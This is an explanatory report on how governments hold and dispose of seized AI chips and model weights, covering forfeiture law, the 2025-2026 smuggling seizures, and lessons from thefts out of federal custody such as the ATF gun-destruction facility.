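# Custody and destruction of seized AI chips and model weights

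## What is seized, and what custody and destruction mean

To stop someone from running an advanced AI model, a government can seize the AI chips or the model weights. Governments have seized AI chips since 2025, and regulators have ordered companies to delete models. Whoever seizes chips or weights must keep them out of use until a court or agency decides what happens to them, then sell, return or destroy them. Most of the rules for this come from older kinds of property, such as cars, cash and hard drives. They suit chips reasonably well but models much less well, because a model is a file, and agents who seize one copy may leave an identical one behind.

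### The chip, the server and the file

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. NVIDIA, the American company that designs the best-known ones, sells its H100 and H200 as graphics processing units (GPUs), so called because such chips were first made for computer graphics. Agents usually find AI chips inside a server, a computer built to fit in a data-centre rack. NVIDIA's own DGX H100 server contains eight H100 chips, two ordinary Intel processors, drives, network cards and six power supplies, in a case 36 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep. It weighs up to 130 kg, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and needs at least three working power supplies to start. The later B200 server weighs up to 142 kg, by NVIDIA's figures.

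Model weights are the numbers, also called parameters, that training produces and that are stored in a file. To run the model, a computer combines the user's input with these numbers, layer after layer, to produce an answer. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Without the file, the chips can still run other models.

The file is stored on drives, either in the server itself or in shared storage elsewhere in the building. When an operator starts the model, the server loads the file into the working memory attached to the AI chips, which do the computation. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), a guide for evidence handlers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that memory needs power to hold data, while storage keeps its copy with the power off. Agents who unplug a running server therefore erase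 the model from the chips' memory but not from the drives.

A seized server's eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Its drives hold far more: eight store 3.84 terabytes of data each, and two of 1.92 terabytes each are for the operating system. The two operating system drives mirror each other, so a person who removes one has everything stored on the pair. Each file on the data drives is split across all eight, so one drive alone yields only fragments. A new server seized in its shipping crate has NVIDIA's system software on its drives and, presumably, no model.

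Removing a server's drives does not remove all the parts that can store data without power. Dell lists several others on the main board of the PowerEdge XE2420, one of its smaller servers. Most hold very little, but one holds 8 gigabytes. That is far too small for a frontier model, but enough for a model of seven billion parameters at one byte per parameter. This part belongs to the server's management controller, so it would be an unusual place to store a model.

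Stored data does not last forever either. Guttman and colleagues estimate that an unpowered solid-state drive, the kind in these servers, is readable with very high confidence for less than a year. That figure is a cautious minimum for archivists, and Guttman and colleagues expect most media to last longer, so it would be a mistake to count on data loss in storage as a form of erasure.

### The arithmetic of size

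A large model might have a trillion parameters. Stored at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, its weights take up 1 terabyte. That is too big for the memory of the eight H100s, but it fits in the 1,128 gigabytes that NVIDIA gives for the eight-chip H200 server. It also fits on one of the H100 server's two small system drives, each a bare circuit board that a person could hide in a closed hand. A current eight-chip server from Dell can hold 153.6 terabytes on ten drives, so each drive has room for fifteen copies.

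The time needed to send the file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. An ordinary management port on the H200 server runs at 10 gigabits per second, so sending 8 trillion bits through it takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. Developers also store models at higher or lower precision, which changes the file size and the transfer time in proportion.

| Bits per parameter | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second | At 400 gigabits per second |
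|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 1 hour 7 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4 hours 27 minutes | 26 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

These are best cases, because real links carry overhead and no single drive could write fast enough to keep up with the last column, which is the top speed of the H200 server's main network ports. But taking two or three times as long would make little difference to someone who had all night.

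Moving the server takes a vehicle and at least two strong people, and running it afterwards takes a heavy electrical supply and cooling. A thief can instead open the case and take only the chips, which are much lighter. An inventory that counts servers but not chips would not reveal this theft, since the closed case looks the same. Anyone who opens the case can see that the chips are gone, whereas copying a file removes nothing.

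### From seizure to disposal

Suppose federal agents in the United States find one eight-chip server in a warehouse. Other countries use different names for the steps that follow, but the sequence is broadly similar.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Asset Forfeiture Policy Manual* (2025) defines seizure, the first step, as physically restraining an asset or transferring it from its owner or possessor to the government's custody or control. Agents normally have a warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause. Prosecutors can also ask for a restraining order, which typically leaves the asset where it is and requires its holder to preserve it. That may be enough for a car, but it would leave model weights with someone who has a reason to copy them.

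Seizing a server gives the government possession of it, but ownership passes only with forfeiture. An agency can declare an administrative forfeiture without going to court. If someone files a claim to the server, prosecutors generally have 90 days to return it, bring a civil forfeiture case, or both obtain an indictment that covers the server and secure the right to keep holding it. Criminal forfeiture is part of the prosecution of a person, while a civil forfeiture case is against the property itself, which the IRS's *Civil Seizure and Forfeiture* describes as "accused of wrongdoing".

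While a seized server is evidence, the agency that seized it stores it. Afterwards it goes to a custodian, which is usually the U.S. Marshals Service for Justice Department agencies and generally a contractor for agencies in the Treasury's forfeiture programme, some of which are part of Homeland Security. The Justice Department requires prosecutors and participating agencies to record everything they seize for forfeiture in one tracking database. It also forbids officials and contractors to use seized property before forfeiture, so an agency may not run the server for its own computing. A prosecutor can ask a court for an exception, for example when a seized ranch must keep operating to hold its value.

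Chain of custody is the record of who held an item, where and when, from seizure to final disposal. NIST's glossary entry *Chain of Custody* describes it as documenting each person who handled the evidence, and the date, time and reason for each transfer. NIST's *Chain Of Custody Records*, from a lexicon of forensic science, extends the record to the item's disposition. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, also applies the term to equipment, systems and data that nobody intends to use as evidence.

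A complete chain of custody consists of entries people made to record who was responsible for the server on a given day. Someone still has to go and check that the server is on the shelf today with eight chips in it. Diversion occurs when a seized item, or a copy of it, reaches someone with no right to it, and it can go unnoticed until someone checks, even if the paperwork is perfect.

The last step is disposal, in which the government may sell a forfeited server, assign it to official use or destroy it. A sale can also come before forfeiture. The U.S. Department of Justice favours early sale for goods that have a volatile value, are extremely expensive to maintain or raise unusual security concerns. AI chips seem to qualify on the first ground because they lose value as faster ones appear. Although a sale to a lawful buyer is not diversion, it puts the chips back into circulation, where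 someone can divert them again.

### What counts as destroyed

A chip is destroyed when it can never compute again, and weights are destroyed when nobody can recover them. Wiping every drive in the server leaves its eight chips working, while crushing only the chips leaves the model intact on the drives.

The standard vocabulary concerns only data. Sanitization is the process of making data on a storage device unrecoverable, and NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, in the revision of September 2025, qualifies this with the phrase "for a given level of effort". The qualification is an honest one. Data that a curious buyer cannot read may still be within reach of a state laboratory. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, sort the methods by the effort they defeat:

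- To *clear* a drive is to overwrite or reset everything that a user can reach, which stops simple recovery through the ordinary interface.
- To *purge* it is to put the data beyond state-of-the-art laboratory techniques while leaving the drive potentially reusable.
- To *destroy* it is to reach the same level of protection and make the drive unusable for storage as well.

One way to purge a drive is cryptographic erasure. If the data is encrypted, a technician can make it unreadable by destroying every copy of the key and leaving the encrypted data on the drive. NVIDIA's H100 server has self-encrypting data drives, which makes this possible in principle.

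Whoever does the work may then sign a destruction certificate, which records that a named item was destroyed, by whom, how and when. Like an entry in the chain of custody, it is a person's statement about an event. A proof of erasure is meant to be stronger, because it is a protocol in which the device itself shows a verifier that its memory has been overwritten. Both the certificate and the proof concern a particular device. Chandramouli and Hibbard explicitly assume that an organization already knows where its information is, and warn that one that doesn't will probably lose control of some of it. That assumption is fair for a company retiring its own laptops, but when a government has taken one server from a smuggler or a defiant company, the main thing it does not know is often where other copies of the data are.

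### Two questions

Any claim that seized AI goods are out of use depends on whether everything seized is still in custody or has been destroyed, and whether anything equivalent remains elsewhere.

For chips, most of the risk concerns the first question. If a smuggler has ten servers and agents take nine, he is left with a tenth of his computing power and can get more only by buying, stealing or retrieving hardware. The second question still matters because there may be another warehouse, but each server that agents find reduces the number he has left.

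The first question matters less for weights. A person who has ten copies of a model and loses nine can still do almost everything he could before, even if the nine are held securely and completely destroyed. The question still matters somewhat, because the seized copy might be the only one outside the developer's control, and a leak from the evidence room would then create a holder where there had been none. Leaks of other digital material give some idea of how easily that happens.

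Police seize cryptocurrency by moving it to an account they control, after which the former owner no longer has it. This works because a shared ledger records a single holder for each coin. Weights have no such ledger, and police who seize one copy can't tell from it how many others exist.

Ordinary forensic practice adds to the number of copies. Guttman and colleagues recommend that examiners work from an exact copy of a seized drive, which leaves at least two copies of the evidence, and that they keep a backup at another site in case of fire. They also allow the original device to go back to its owner after copying. These practices are sensible for a phone full of messages, where the danger is losing evidence, but each needs rethinking for model weights, where the danger is that they will spread. Returning the original device would also return the model unless somebody wiped the drive first.

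Hashing, the usual check on a digital file, does not help with the second question either. A hash is a short string computed from the whole file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. If the hash taken at seizure matches the hash taken five years later, the file in the evidence room is almost certainly the one that the agents found, but the match does not show whether other copies exist. Searching for copies by hash would also miss a model that someone had rounded from 8 bits per parameter to 4, or trained a little further, although either version might serve its holder just as well. The second question therefore covers anything *equivalent*, not just identical files.

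The two questions draw on very different kinds of evidence. Seizure cases show what governments take and what the law then lets them do with it. Audits and thefts indicate how often official stores lose things, though for goods other than AI chips. Laboratory tests can show whether a method ruins a given chip or drive, and a mathematical proof can establish, under stated assumptions, whether one device has overwritten its memory. None of this evidence covers copies held elsewhere. The evidence on those comes from past leaks, the record of companies under deletion orders (legal orders to destroy a model), and the experience of arms inspectors, who have long had to ask whether a state declared everything it had.

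## Chip seizures since 2025 and what the law does with the goods

Most of the large figures in news about AI chip smuggling are for chips that governments never seized. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, and prosecutors accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times, in *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), reported the charges but no seizure of servers.

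In a much larger case, prosecutors say that three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, conspired to send about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he helped set out dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection, The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The real servers had already gone to China, so agents could not have seized them there even with a warrant.

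The goods that governments are known to have seized are worth tens of millions of dollars.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The best-documented American seizures come from Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors announced on December 8, 2025. In *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Justice Department valued the seizures at more than $50 million. It described everything seized as GPUs in the subheading but as "Nvidia technologies and cash" in the text, so the value of the chips alone is uncertain.

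Prosecutors say that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who runs an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. The Wire China, a magazine on the Chinese economy, reported that both pleaded not guilty.

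The 50 figure includes cash, and the 160 figure seems to include chips that Hsu agreed to buy but never received, so dividing one by the other would not give a seizure rate.

The main seizure took place in New Jersey in May 2025. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) describes it in the sworn account of a special agent of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. On May 12 an undercover agent visited a warehouse and watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels with SANDKYAN labels, apparently for an invented brand. The next day agents moved the chips to a government-controlled building.

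The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. One offered him $1 million to return them if a team could inspect them first. On May 27, six inspectors opened every box while agents watched, and a conspirator then wired the money to a bank account the government had set up. Three trucks came for the chips the next morning, but BIS agents detained everything and moved it to government storage. The offer was about 3% of the goods' value, which gives a rough idea of what smugglers would pay a dishonest warehouse keeper.

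BIS and the smugglers each listed the goods, and baseboards were the main item on both lists. A baseboard is a circuit board that joins up to eight AI chips.

| Fox's list of what BIS detained | The inspectors' list |
|---|---|
| 91 baseboards with eight H200s each | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 20 baseboards with eight A100s each, and 23 baseboards of unknown model | 43 A100 modules |
| 31 servers | 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards |
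| 14 boxes of ten H200s each | 14 cards |

Both lists come to 179 items if each box counts as one, so presumably nothing went missing. The inspectors' list also suggests that the 23 boards agents couldn't identify because of altered labels carry A100s, an older Nvidia chip. But an agency can evidently know how many boxes it holds without knowing how many chips are in them. The number of loose H200s could be 140 by Fox's list or 14 by the inspectors', and the smugglers wrote of 100 in a later memo.

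Fox valued the baseboards and servers at about $30.3 million. BIS had already stopped another of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025. The Wire China reported that this shipment contained the first 32 baseboards of a 300-board order worth $55.6 million. At the order's average price, those 32 were worth about $5.9 million. In June 2025 BIS detained 85 loose A100s, worth about $663,000, that had passed through the offices of Yuan's company. Together with the $1 million payment, these goods total about $38 million. The rest of the announced total may be other chips or cash.

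In a separate case against Hon Ning Ho of Tampa, Florida, and others, the Justice Department said it would seek forfeiture of 50 H200s.

### Malaysia and Taiwan

On June 5, 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and seized 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The servers were bound for another Asian country, and the shipper had declared them as "computer components". Malay Mail reported their value as 52.9 million ringgit.

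On October 15 officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, falsely declared as electronic components. The Associated Press (2026) put their value at about 50 million ringgit, or $12.2 million, and CNA, in *AI chips worth US$12.1 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, put it at 49.5 million ringgit. Each October server was therefore worth more than twice as much as each June server. The later shipment probably held newer chips, or more chips per server, but customs did not name the model.

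Customs officials linked both shipments to a syndicate behind at least five cases, with seized goods worth more than 100 million ringgit. The June and October shipments alone were worth about 102 million ringgit, so either the other cases were small or the official total is imprecise.

Taiwanese prosecutors searched 12 locations in May 2026 and sought to detain three people suspected of forging documents to send Super Micro servers to China. Tom's Hardware reported that the case involved around 50 servers but did not report that prosecutors had seized any (*Taiwan raids 12 locations in its first formal crackdown*). Nine people in Taiwan faced indictment in September over exports of the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, according to Tom's Hardware (*California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

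| Case | Alleged smuggling | Goods that officials took | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro associates, charged March 2026 | About $2.5 billion | No seizure reported | US export controls and smuggling law |
| Lui, arrested October 2026 | More than $300 million | No seizure reported | US export controls and smuggling law |
| Operation Gatekeeper, announced December 2025 | At least $160 million | More than $50 million, including cash | US export controls and smuggling law |
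| Kuala Lumpur, June 5, 2026 | 72 servers | All 72 | Strategic Trade Act 2010 |
| Kuala Lumpur, October 15, 2026 | 30 servers | All 30 | Re-export without a permit |
| Taiwan, May 2026 | About 50 servers | No seizure reported | Forgery of shipping documents |

### How American law handles the goods

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on how powerful the chip is. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Gong, explains that the controls on China cover chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, as well as chips that score at least 1,600 and pack enough of that performance into a small area. Exporting A100, H100 or H200 chips to China required a licence at the time, and neither Yuan's company nor the smugglers had one. Prosecutors charged Yuan under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which carries up to 20 years in prison,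 and Gong with conspiring to break the older law against smuggling goods out of the country.

BIS usually starts by detaining a shipment, holding it while the exporter explains the transaction. Fox referred to detention throughout, whereas the Justice Department later announced seizures. In both cases the government holds the goods but does not own them, though an exporter may recover a detained shipment by producing the right papers.

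Agents can hold chips as evidence, for forfeiture, or for both. Evidence normally goes back to its owner when the case is over, so prosecutors who want the government to keep the chips must also pursue forfeiture. In a criminal case, the Justice Department's *Asset Forfeiture Policy Manual 2023* (2023) requires them to give notice of forfeiture in the charging document, as they did for Ho's 50 H200s. Criminal forfeiture also requires a conviction. Prosecutors can bring a civil case against the chips themselves, even at the same time as the criminal case, which helps when they can't bring the people behind a shipment to court. Several of the alleged conspirators in Gatekeeper, for example, appear to be in China.

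*9-111.000*, the Justice Department's general policy on seizures, usually requires goods such as chips to have at least $1,000 of net equity, the value left after any debts secured on them. One A100 is worth about $7,800 by Fox's figures, well above that minimum. Prosecutors and agents are supposed to plan the storage of difficult property before they seize it, but they may have little time. In New Jersey, agents removed the chips three days after first hearing of them. When there's no time to plan, the seizing agency may have to look after the property until the U.S. Marshals Service has assessed it.

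It is also unclear who should store chips from a case like this, since the usual custodian depends on which department made the seizure. Gatekeeper involved the FBI (Justice Department), Homeland Security's investigators and BIS (Commerce Department). Fox mentioned only a "government storage facility".

Criminal forfeiture takes only what the convicted person owned, so a court must hear anyone else who claims the chips before the government has clear title. An owner can also petition the Justice Department to give up some or all of the forfeited property, a process called remission.

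The New Jersey goods show how hard it can be to establish ownership. Soon after they disappeared, a company registered in Colorado sent a legal demand for them. An invoice from one pallet named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. The smugglers wrote in their memo that 100 H200 cards had "another owner", and they called the Colorado company a shell that could not survive close scrutiny by BIS.

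They tried to build a better claim anyway by drafting a chain of transactions in which a Singapore company sold the equipment to the Colorado company, which leased it to Yuan's firm. They filled in end-user forms that gave purposes such as research computing, and considered making a simple website for the shell company. Yuan worried that the dates would not match and that BIS would notice. He was probably right, but a busier agency with fewer informants might have accepted the papers. An official checking such a claim should rely more on bank records than on contracts, because claimants can write contracts after the seizure.

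### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Customs officers are investigating the June shipment under section 12 of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010. Malay Mail reported that the officers suspected dealings in "unlisted items", goods that are not on the country's control list. Anyone moving advanced AI chips through Malaysia must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reason to suspect, that someone may use the chips for activities the Act restricts. *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, in The Straits Times, reports that customs also said the re-export needed a permit.

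An American prosecutor can start by showing that a chip, such as an H200, went to China without a licence. The Malaysian duty to notify depends more on what the shipper knew or suspected about how the chip would be used. That may be harder to prove against a local freight company that handled a sealed crate, although a false customs declaration helps.

Both shipments were in transit through Malaysia, so their owners may have no assets or staff there. An innocent seller and a smuggler might both want the servers back, and customs would have to tell them apart using documents from several countries. The Straits Times reported that officials had "confiscated" the June servers, while Malay Mail reported that they had seized them for investigation. Neither word establishes that Malaysia owns the servers. On October 28, almost five months after the June seizure, customs officials still declined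 to give details because the investigation was open.

### Sell, use, destroy or return

Selling is the obvious choice for valuable goods, and the Justice Department already favours early sale where prices are volatile. If the New Jersey goods lose a quarter of their value each year, an assumed rate rather than a measured one, they would fall from $30.3 million to $22.7 million after one year and $17 million after two. Prices in the case also suggest that chips lose value as they age. Hsu's 300-board order works out at about $23,000 per H100 or H200, compared with Fox's $7,800 for an A100. The A100 is also less powerful, so age explains only part of the gap.

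If a defendant objects that the chips are evidence, prosecutors could photograph and test them all, keep one of each type and ask the court for permission to sell the rest. Justice Department policy treats seized cash similarly. Agents photograph the money where appropriate, for use in court, and deposit it. The government would hold the proceeds from the chips until the verdict, and an acquitted owner would receive money instead of the chips sold.

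The harder problem is that a buyer might smuggle the chips abroad. Hsu bought his from the computer maker Lenovo in what the company called "a standard U.S. domestic sale". He told its compliance staff that his first order was for an American user, but the chips went to China through Singapore and Hong Kong. A government auction would also be a domestic sale, and a buyer could lie in the same way, which would embarrass the Marshals Service. Officials could reduce the risk by selling only to buyers who already run data centres in the country, and by returning later to check that the chips are there. Fewer bidders would mean a lower price, but that seems worth accepting.

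Keeping the chips for official use involves no buyer. The 91 H200 baseboards alone carry 728 chips, which would be a substantial gift to a public university or a government laboratory, but each board must be installed in a server before it can run. At the 10.2 kilowatts that NVIDIA gives for its own eight-chip H100 server, 91 servers would draw almost a megawatt. Strangers have also opened the boxes and relabelled the parts, so a laboratory with sensitive work would want to examine each board first. An agency that gets computing power from seizures also has a reason to seize more chips and to resist returning them to an owner with a good claim.

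Destruction is the only outcome that rules out resale to a smuggler, but it wastes tens of millions of dollars and barely reduces the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's data-centre business took in $75.2 billion in one quarter in early 2026, about 2,500 times the value of the New Jersey goods. The smuggler loses his chips whether the government destroys them or sells them to someone else, so destruction leaves him no worse off than a sale would.

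Destruction adds protection against a later theft or a bad sale, which has some value even for small numbers of chips. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that quantities like these may go to research institutions or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. Still, a careful sale looks better for a chip that any American company may lawfully buy. Destruction would make more sense if the law forbade almost everyone to own the chip, or if officials could not check on a buyer.

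The law sometimes requires officials to return seized chips, for instance when a claimant turns out to be an honest owner, or when the government drops the case and has no other ground to keep them. Officials can't refuse just because the chips are dangerous in the wrong hands, but they can check who will receive them. An owner who gets the chips back still needs a licence to export them to China.

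### The H200 changes status

Hours after the Gatekeeper announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia ship H200s to vetted customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 was one of the two chips that the charges concerned, and The Wire China noted that many of the smugglers' chips were H200s.

Lawyers for one of the two defendants used the announcement to argue that records of Trump's deliberations about Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026 Kenneth Hoyt, the federal judge in Houston, ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic White House material, and had indicated he would dismiss the case if they did not. Bloomberg Tax, in *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), reported that prosecutors claimed privilege and maintained that exports of the chips were still unlicensed at the time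 of the alleged scheme.

Hoyt withdrew his demand for White House records on June 15, the day the trial was due to begin. The same order delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). By early October, news outlets had reported no verdict or dismissal, and no sentence for Hsu.

The prosecutors seem to have the better argument on guilt. A licence that an exporter might get in 2026 does not cover a shipment in 2025. Trump's offer also covered only H200s for vetted customers, while Hsu bought H100s too and the New Jersey goods included A100s. But a jury may struggle to see a grave threat to national security in a chip that the president has since agreed to sell. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages" about the importance of its export controls.

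The change matters more for what the government should do with the chips. If it had destroyed the H200s in the summer of 2025 to keep them from ever reaching China, it would have destroyed chips identical to those it was preparing by December to allow to be sold there. It would also have owed the owner compensation if his claim later succeeded. Selling the chips to an American data centre that summer would have turned out much better, since the government would have had the money and someone would have been using the chips. The new policy also makes a careless sale of H200s less harmful, because vetted Chinese customers may be able to buy the same model openly, but it does not reduce the harm from a careless sale of the A100s from the same warehouse.

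The policy could change again. Its terms were still under negotiation with China in June 2026, so officials holding H200s can't be sure what the chip's status will be when the trial ends. That uncertainty is a reason not to destroy the chips, since destruction is irreversible, but waiting is also a problem because the chips lose value.

The governments did not say in their announcements which choice they made. When the Justice Department announced Gatekeeper, it did not say what would happen to the seized chips, and news reports of the two Malaysian seizures mention no plan for the servers. The last location Fox gave for the New Jersey chips is the government storage facility.

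## What audits and thefts show about government custody

Auditors have had little time to examine how governments store seized AI chips, so the evidence on custody comes from other goods, mainly guns, computer drives and cryptocurrency. Guns are the closest match because they are valuable, carry serial numbers and sell easily to people who should not have them, and because the United States has a facility solely for destroying them.

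### Guns recorded as destroyed

On February 9, 2019, police in Philadelphia stopped a car and found a pistol assembled from parts. Investigators traced the serial numbers on its slide and barrel to an old service pistol of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). According to ATF's records, staff at its disposal facility in Martinsburg, West Virginia, had destroyed that pistol two months earlier.

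DOJ OIG's *Report of Investigation* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. DOJ OIG is the Office of the Inspector General, the Justice Department's internal watchdog. It found that Christopher Yates, a contract guard, had stolen from the facility for about three years. He admitted taking at least 3,000 slides (the upper part of a pistol), ammunition, and 31 guns from criminal investigations. He sold the slides for about $30 each to a man in Pennsylvania, who resold them around the country. By Fox's valuation, one A100 chip is worth as much as 260 of those slides.

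A judge sentenced Yates to 14 years in prison. DOJ OIG found no evidence that anyone else at the facility had helped him, but security there was weak. ATF opened its first Martinsburg building in 2014, and managers expected to lease it for only six months, so they turned down most requests for vaults and better tools. ATF then used the building for another three years. Guards worked nights and weekends when no ATF staff were there and had "unfettered access" to the storage areas, according to DOJ OIG's *Investigative Findings Related to the Theft of Firearms, Firearms Parts, and Ammunition* (2021). At the first building, only the guard on duty watched the cameras.

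Yates took whole guns while they were awaiting destruction. The facility's shredder broke in June 2017, and for about two months staff sent intact guns to Conservit, a scrap company in Maryland. Employees recalled that Conservit turned the shipments away more than six times, because the guns wore out its machines and it preferred more profitable customers. The guns went back to Martinsburg and sat on the floor in large cardboard boxes closed with evidence tape. Several employees estimated that more than 1,000 guns could have been stored this way over weekends. Staff had already counted the guns, so they did not recount them before the next trip.

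One batch of submachine guns shows how little time a thief needs. On a Friday, staff broke the seals on the containers, counted the guns, found none missing and closed the containers without resealing them. Early the following Tuesday, they drove the guns to a scrap yard without counting them again. Agents later found one of these guns in Yates's truck. The Friday count was presumably accurate, but Yates had a weekend shift between the count and the trip to the scrap yard.

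To spare the worn shredder, staff also took the guns apart and shredded only the frames, because American law treats the frame as the firearm. They put the intact slides and barrels in the scrap bin, which stood unlocked overnight. Yates asked employees which serial number mattered most for tracing a gun, learned that it was the one on the frame, and so took slides instead of frames. If a custodian tracks a server by the number on its case, a thief has the same reason to take the chips.

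One guard's thefts made the facility's destruction forms from August 2014 to February 2019 unreliable. DOJ OIG concluded that nobody can now tell which items on those forms were shredded and which were stolen. A pistol that agents found in the guard's truck still worked, although ATF had recorded its destruction in August 2017. After he was sentenced, Philadelphia police found another stolen slide in a murder suspect's car. Its frame was still in Martinsburg, and nobody had yet put it on a destruction list.

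An audit did not detect the thefts. The Trace (2019), a news site that covers gun violence, reported that DOJ OIG had concluded in March 2018 that ATF "maintains effective control over the disposal of firearms". The procedure was reasonable on paper, since two people had to witness each destruction and sign for it. Yates seems never to have needed to forge a signature, because his colleagues signed in good faith for guns and parts he had already taken.

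The older system relied less on paperwork. A former agent told The Trace that he and a colleague once took seized guns to a Ford smelter in Detroit, and that agents signed only after watching the guns be completely destroyed. But the system was slow, because companies destroyed the guns as a favour and field offices had to store them for months. ATF centralized destruction in Martinsburg partly to end those delays, but then created a new backlog there by not paying for repairs.

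### Drives without numbers

A custody record can also fail the day goods arrive. The FBI sends old computers and drives from its headquarters and 36 field offices to one facility for destruction. This equipment is the bureau's own, not seized, but much of it holds sensitive or classified information. While auditing the contractor that destroys it, DOJ OIG saw problems serious enough to report early, in *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Inventory Management* (2024).

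The FBI put a property label on the case of each computer or server, but not on the drives inside. Nobody tracked a drive after it was removed, and FBI policy treated internal drives as expendable items that needed no tracking. Field offices did not always state how many drives they were sending, so staff at the facility could not check that all of them had arrived. Some computers arrived with no drives, and staff confirmed that they would not ask why.

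An employee at the field office, a courier or a warehouse worker could have taken a drive without leaving a gap in the records. That would be a serious weakness in a storage facility for seized AI servers, because a single drive can hold a whole model.

ATF lost track of a shotgun in a similar way. Its academy in Georgia sent the gun to Martinsburg in April 2017, where an employee signed for it and asked for someone to update the database, but nobody did. In May 2018, academy staff took inventory and recorded the shotgun as present, although it had left 13 months earlier. They may have worked from the list without looking for the gun. ATF noticed the mistake in June 2019, and DOJ OIG could not determine what had happened to the shotgun.

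The IRS's *Custody and Storage of Seized Assets* (2024), a manual for the agency's investigators, normally requires the agency and its storage contractor to count seized goods together at the handover. It also allows "custody pending inventory", in which the contractor takes the goods at once and the joint count follows later. This helps agents who have to empty a warehouse in an afternoon, but if something is missing at the later count, each side can blame the other. The agents in New Jersey would have had this problem with their 14 boxes of loose H200s, because the boxes' exact contents were in doubt.

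### Long storage and the queue for destruction

Drives that reached the FBI's facility could wait a long time to be destroyed. The destruction team dealt first with property worth more than $100,000, special cases and anything Top Secret, and left loose drives until last. When auditors visited in October 2023, they found a container of drives with a label dated January 2022. Its plastic wrapping was torn, the boxes inside were open, and some of the drives were marked "Secret". Under these priorities, the team would probably deal with an eight-chip AI server early but leave drives from the same server until last.

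The facility also housed mail and logistics operations, and 395 people had access to it, including 63 contractors from at least 17 companies. No barrier kept them away from the drives. Staff left the destruction area's metal door open at night, and the camera there did not work. The supervisor and a contractor confirmed they would not know if someone took drives from the pallets.

The FBI agreed with all three of DOJ OIG's recommendations. It installed a cage for loose drives and said field offices would record each drive's serial number before shipping it. In June 2024 it was still seeking permission to install new cameras.

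DOJ OIG did not report any drives missing, but this is weak evidence in the FBI's favour because nobody had counted the drives, so a theft would have gone unnoticed. The memorandum is good evidence that someone could have stolen drives, but it doesn't show whether anyone did.

Goods awaiting destruction seem especially vulnerable to theft because the people around them no longer think of them as valuable. Yates told agents that he considered the contents of the scrap bin trash, and that taking parts was "like going out and picking up rocks". ATF also used to record ammunition as destroyed once staff had put it in a disposal bag, so its records would not have shown a theft on the way to the destruction site.

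Seized chips are also likely to spend a long time in storage, since a prosecution can take years. Thieves have less to gain as the chips lose value, so security matters most in the early months, when agents have had the least time to plan.

### Contractors and passwords

Anyone who knows the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the account that holds the coins, can move them from anywhere. On March 4, 2026, police arrested John Daghita, a U.S. government contractor, on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin. He is accused of stealing more than $46 million in cryptocurrency from the U.S. Marshals Service, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FBI Nabs Contractor for Allegedly Stealing Crypto From Marshals* (2026).

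His father runs a company that the Marshals Service hired to manage and sell some of its seized cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *FBI arrests crypto thief accused of stealing $46 million from seized government* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the son worked on the contract himself or secretly used his father's access. Prosecutors had not formally charged him when he was arrested, so the theft remains an allegation. If it is true, the Marshals Service lost the money to the son of its contractor's head, whom it may never have considered when it chose the company.

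The same risk applies to chips. Under the IRS manual, the storage contractor can hire subcontractors and must look for the most cost-effective facility that meets the requirements. Each subcontractor brings in employees the seizing agency did not choose. In Martinsburg, ATF did not supervise its own guards because another department had hired their company.

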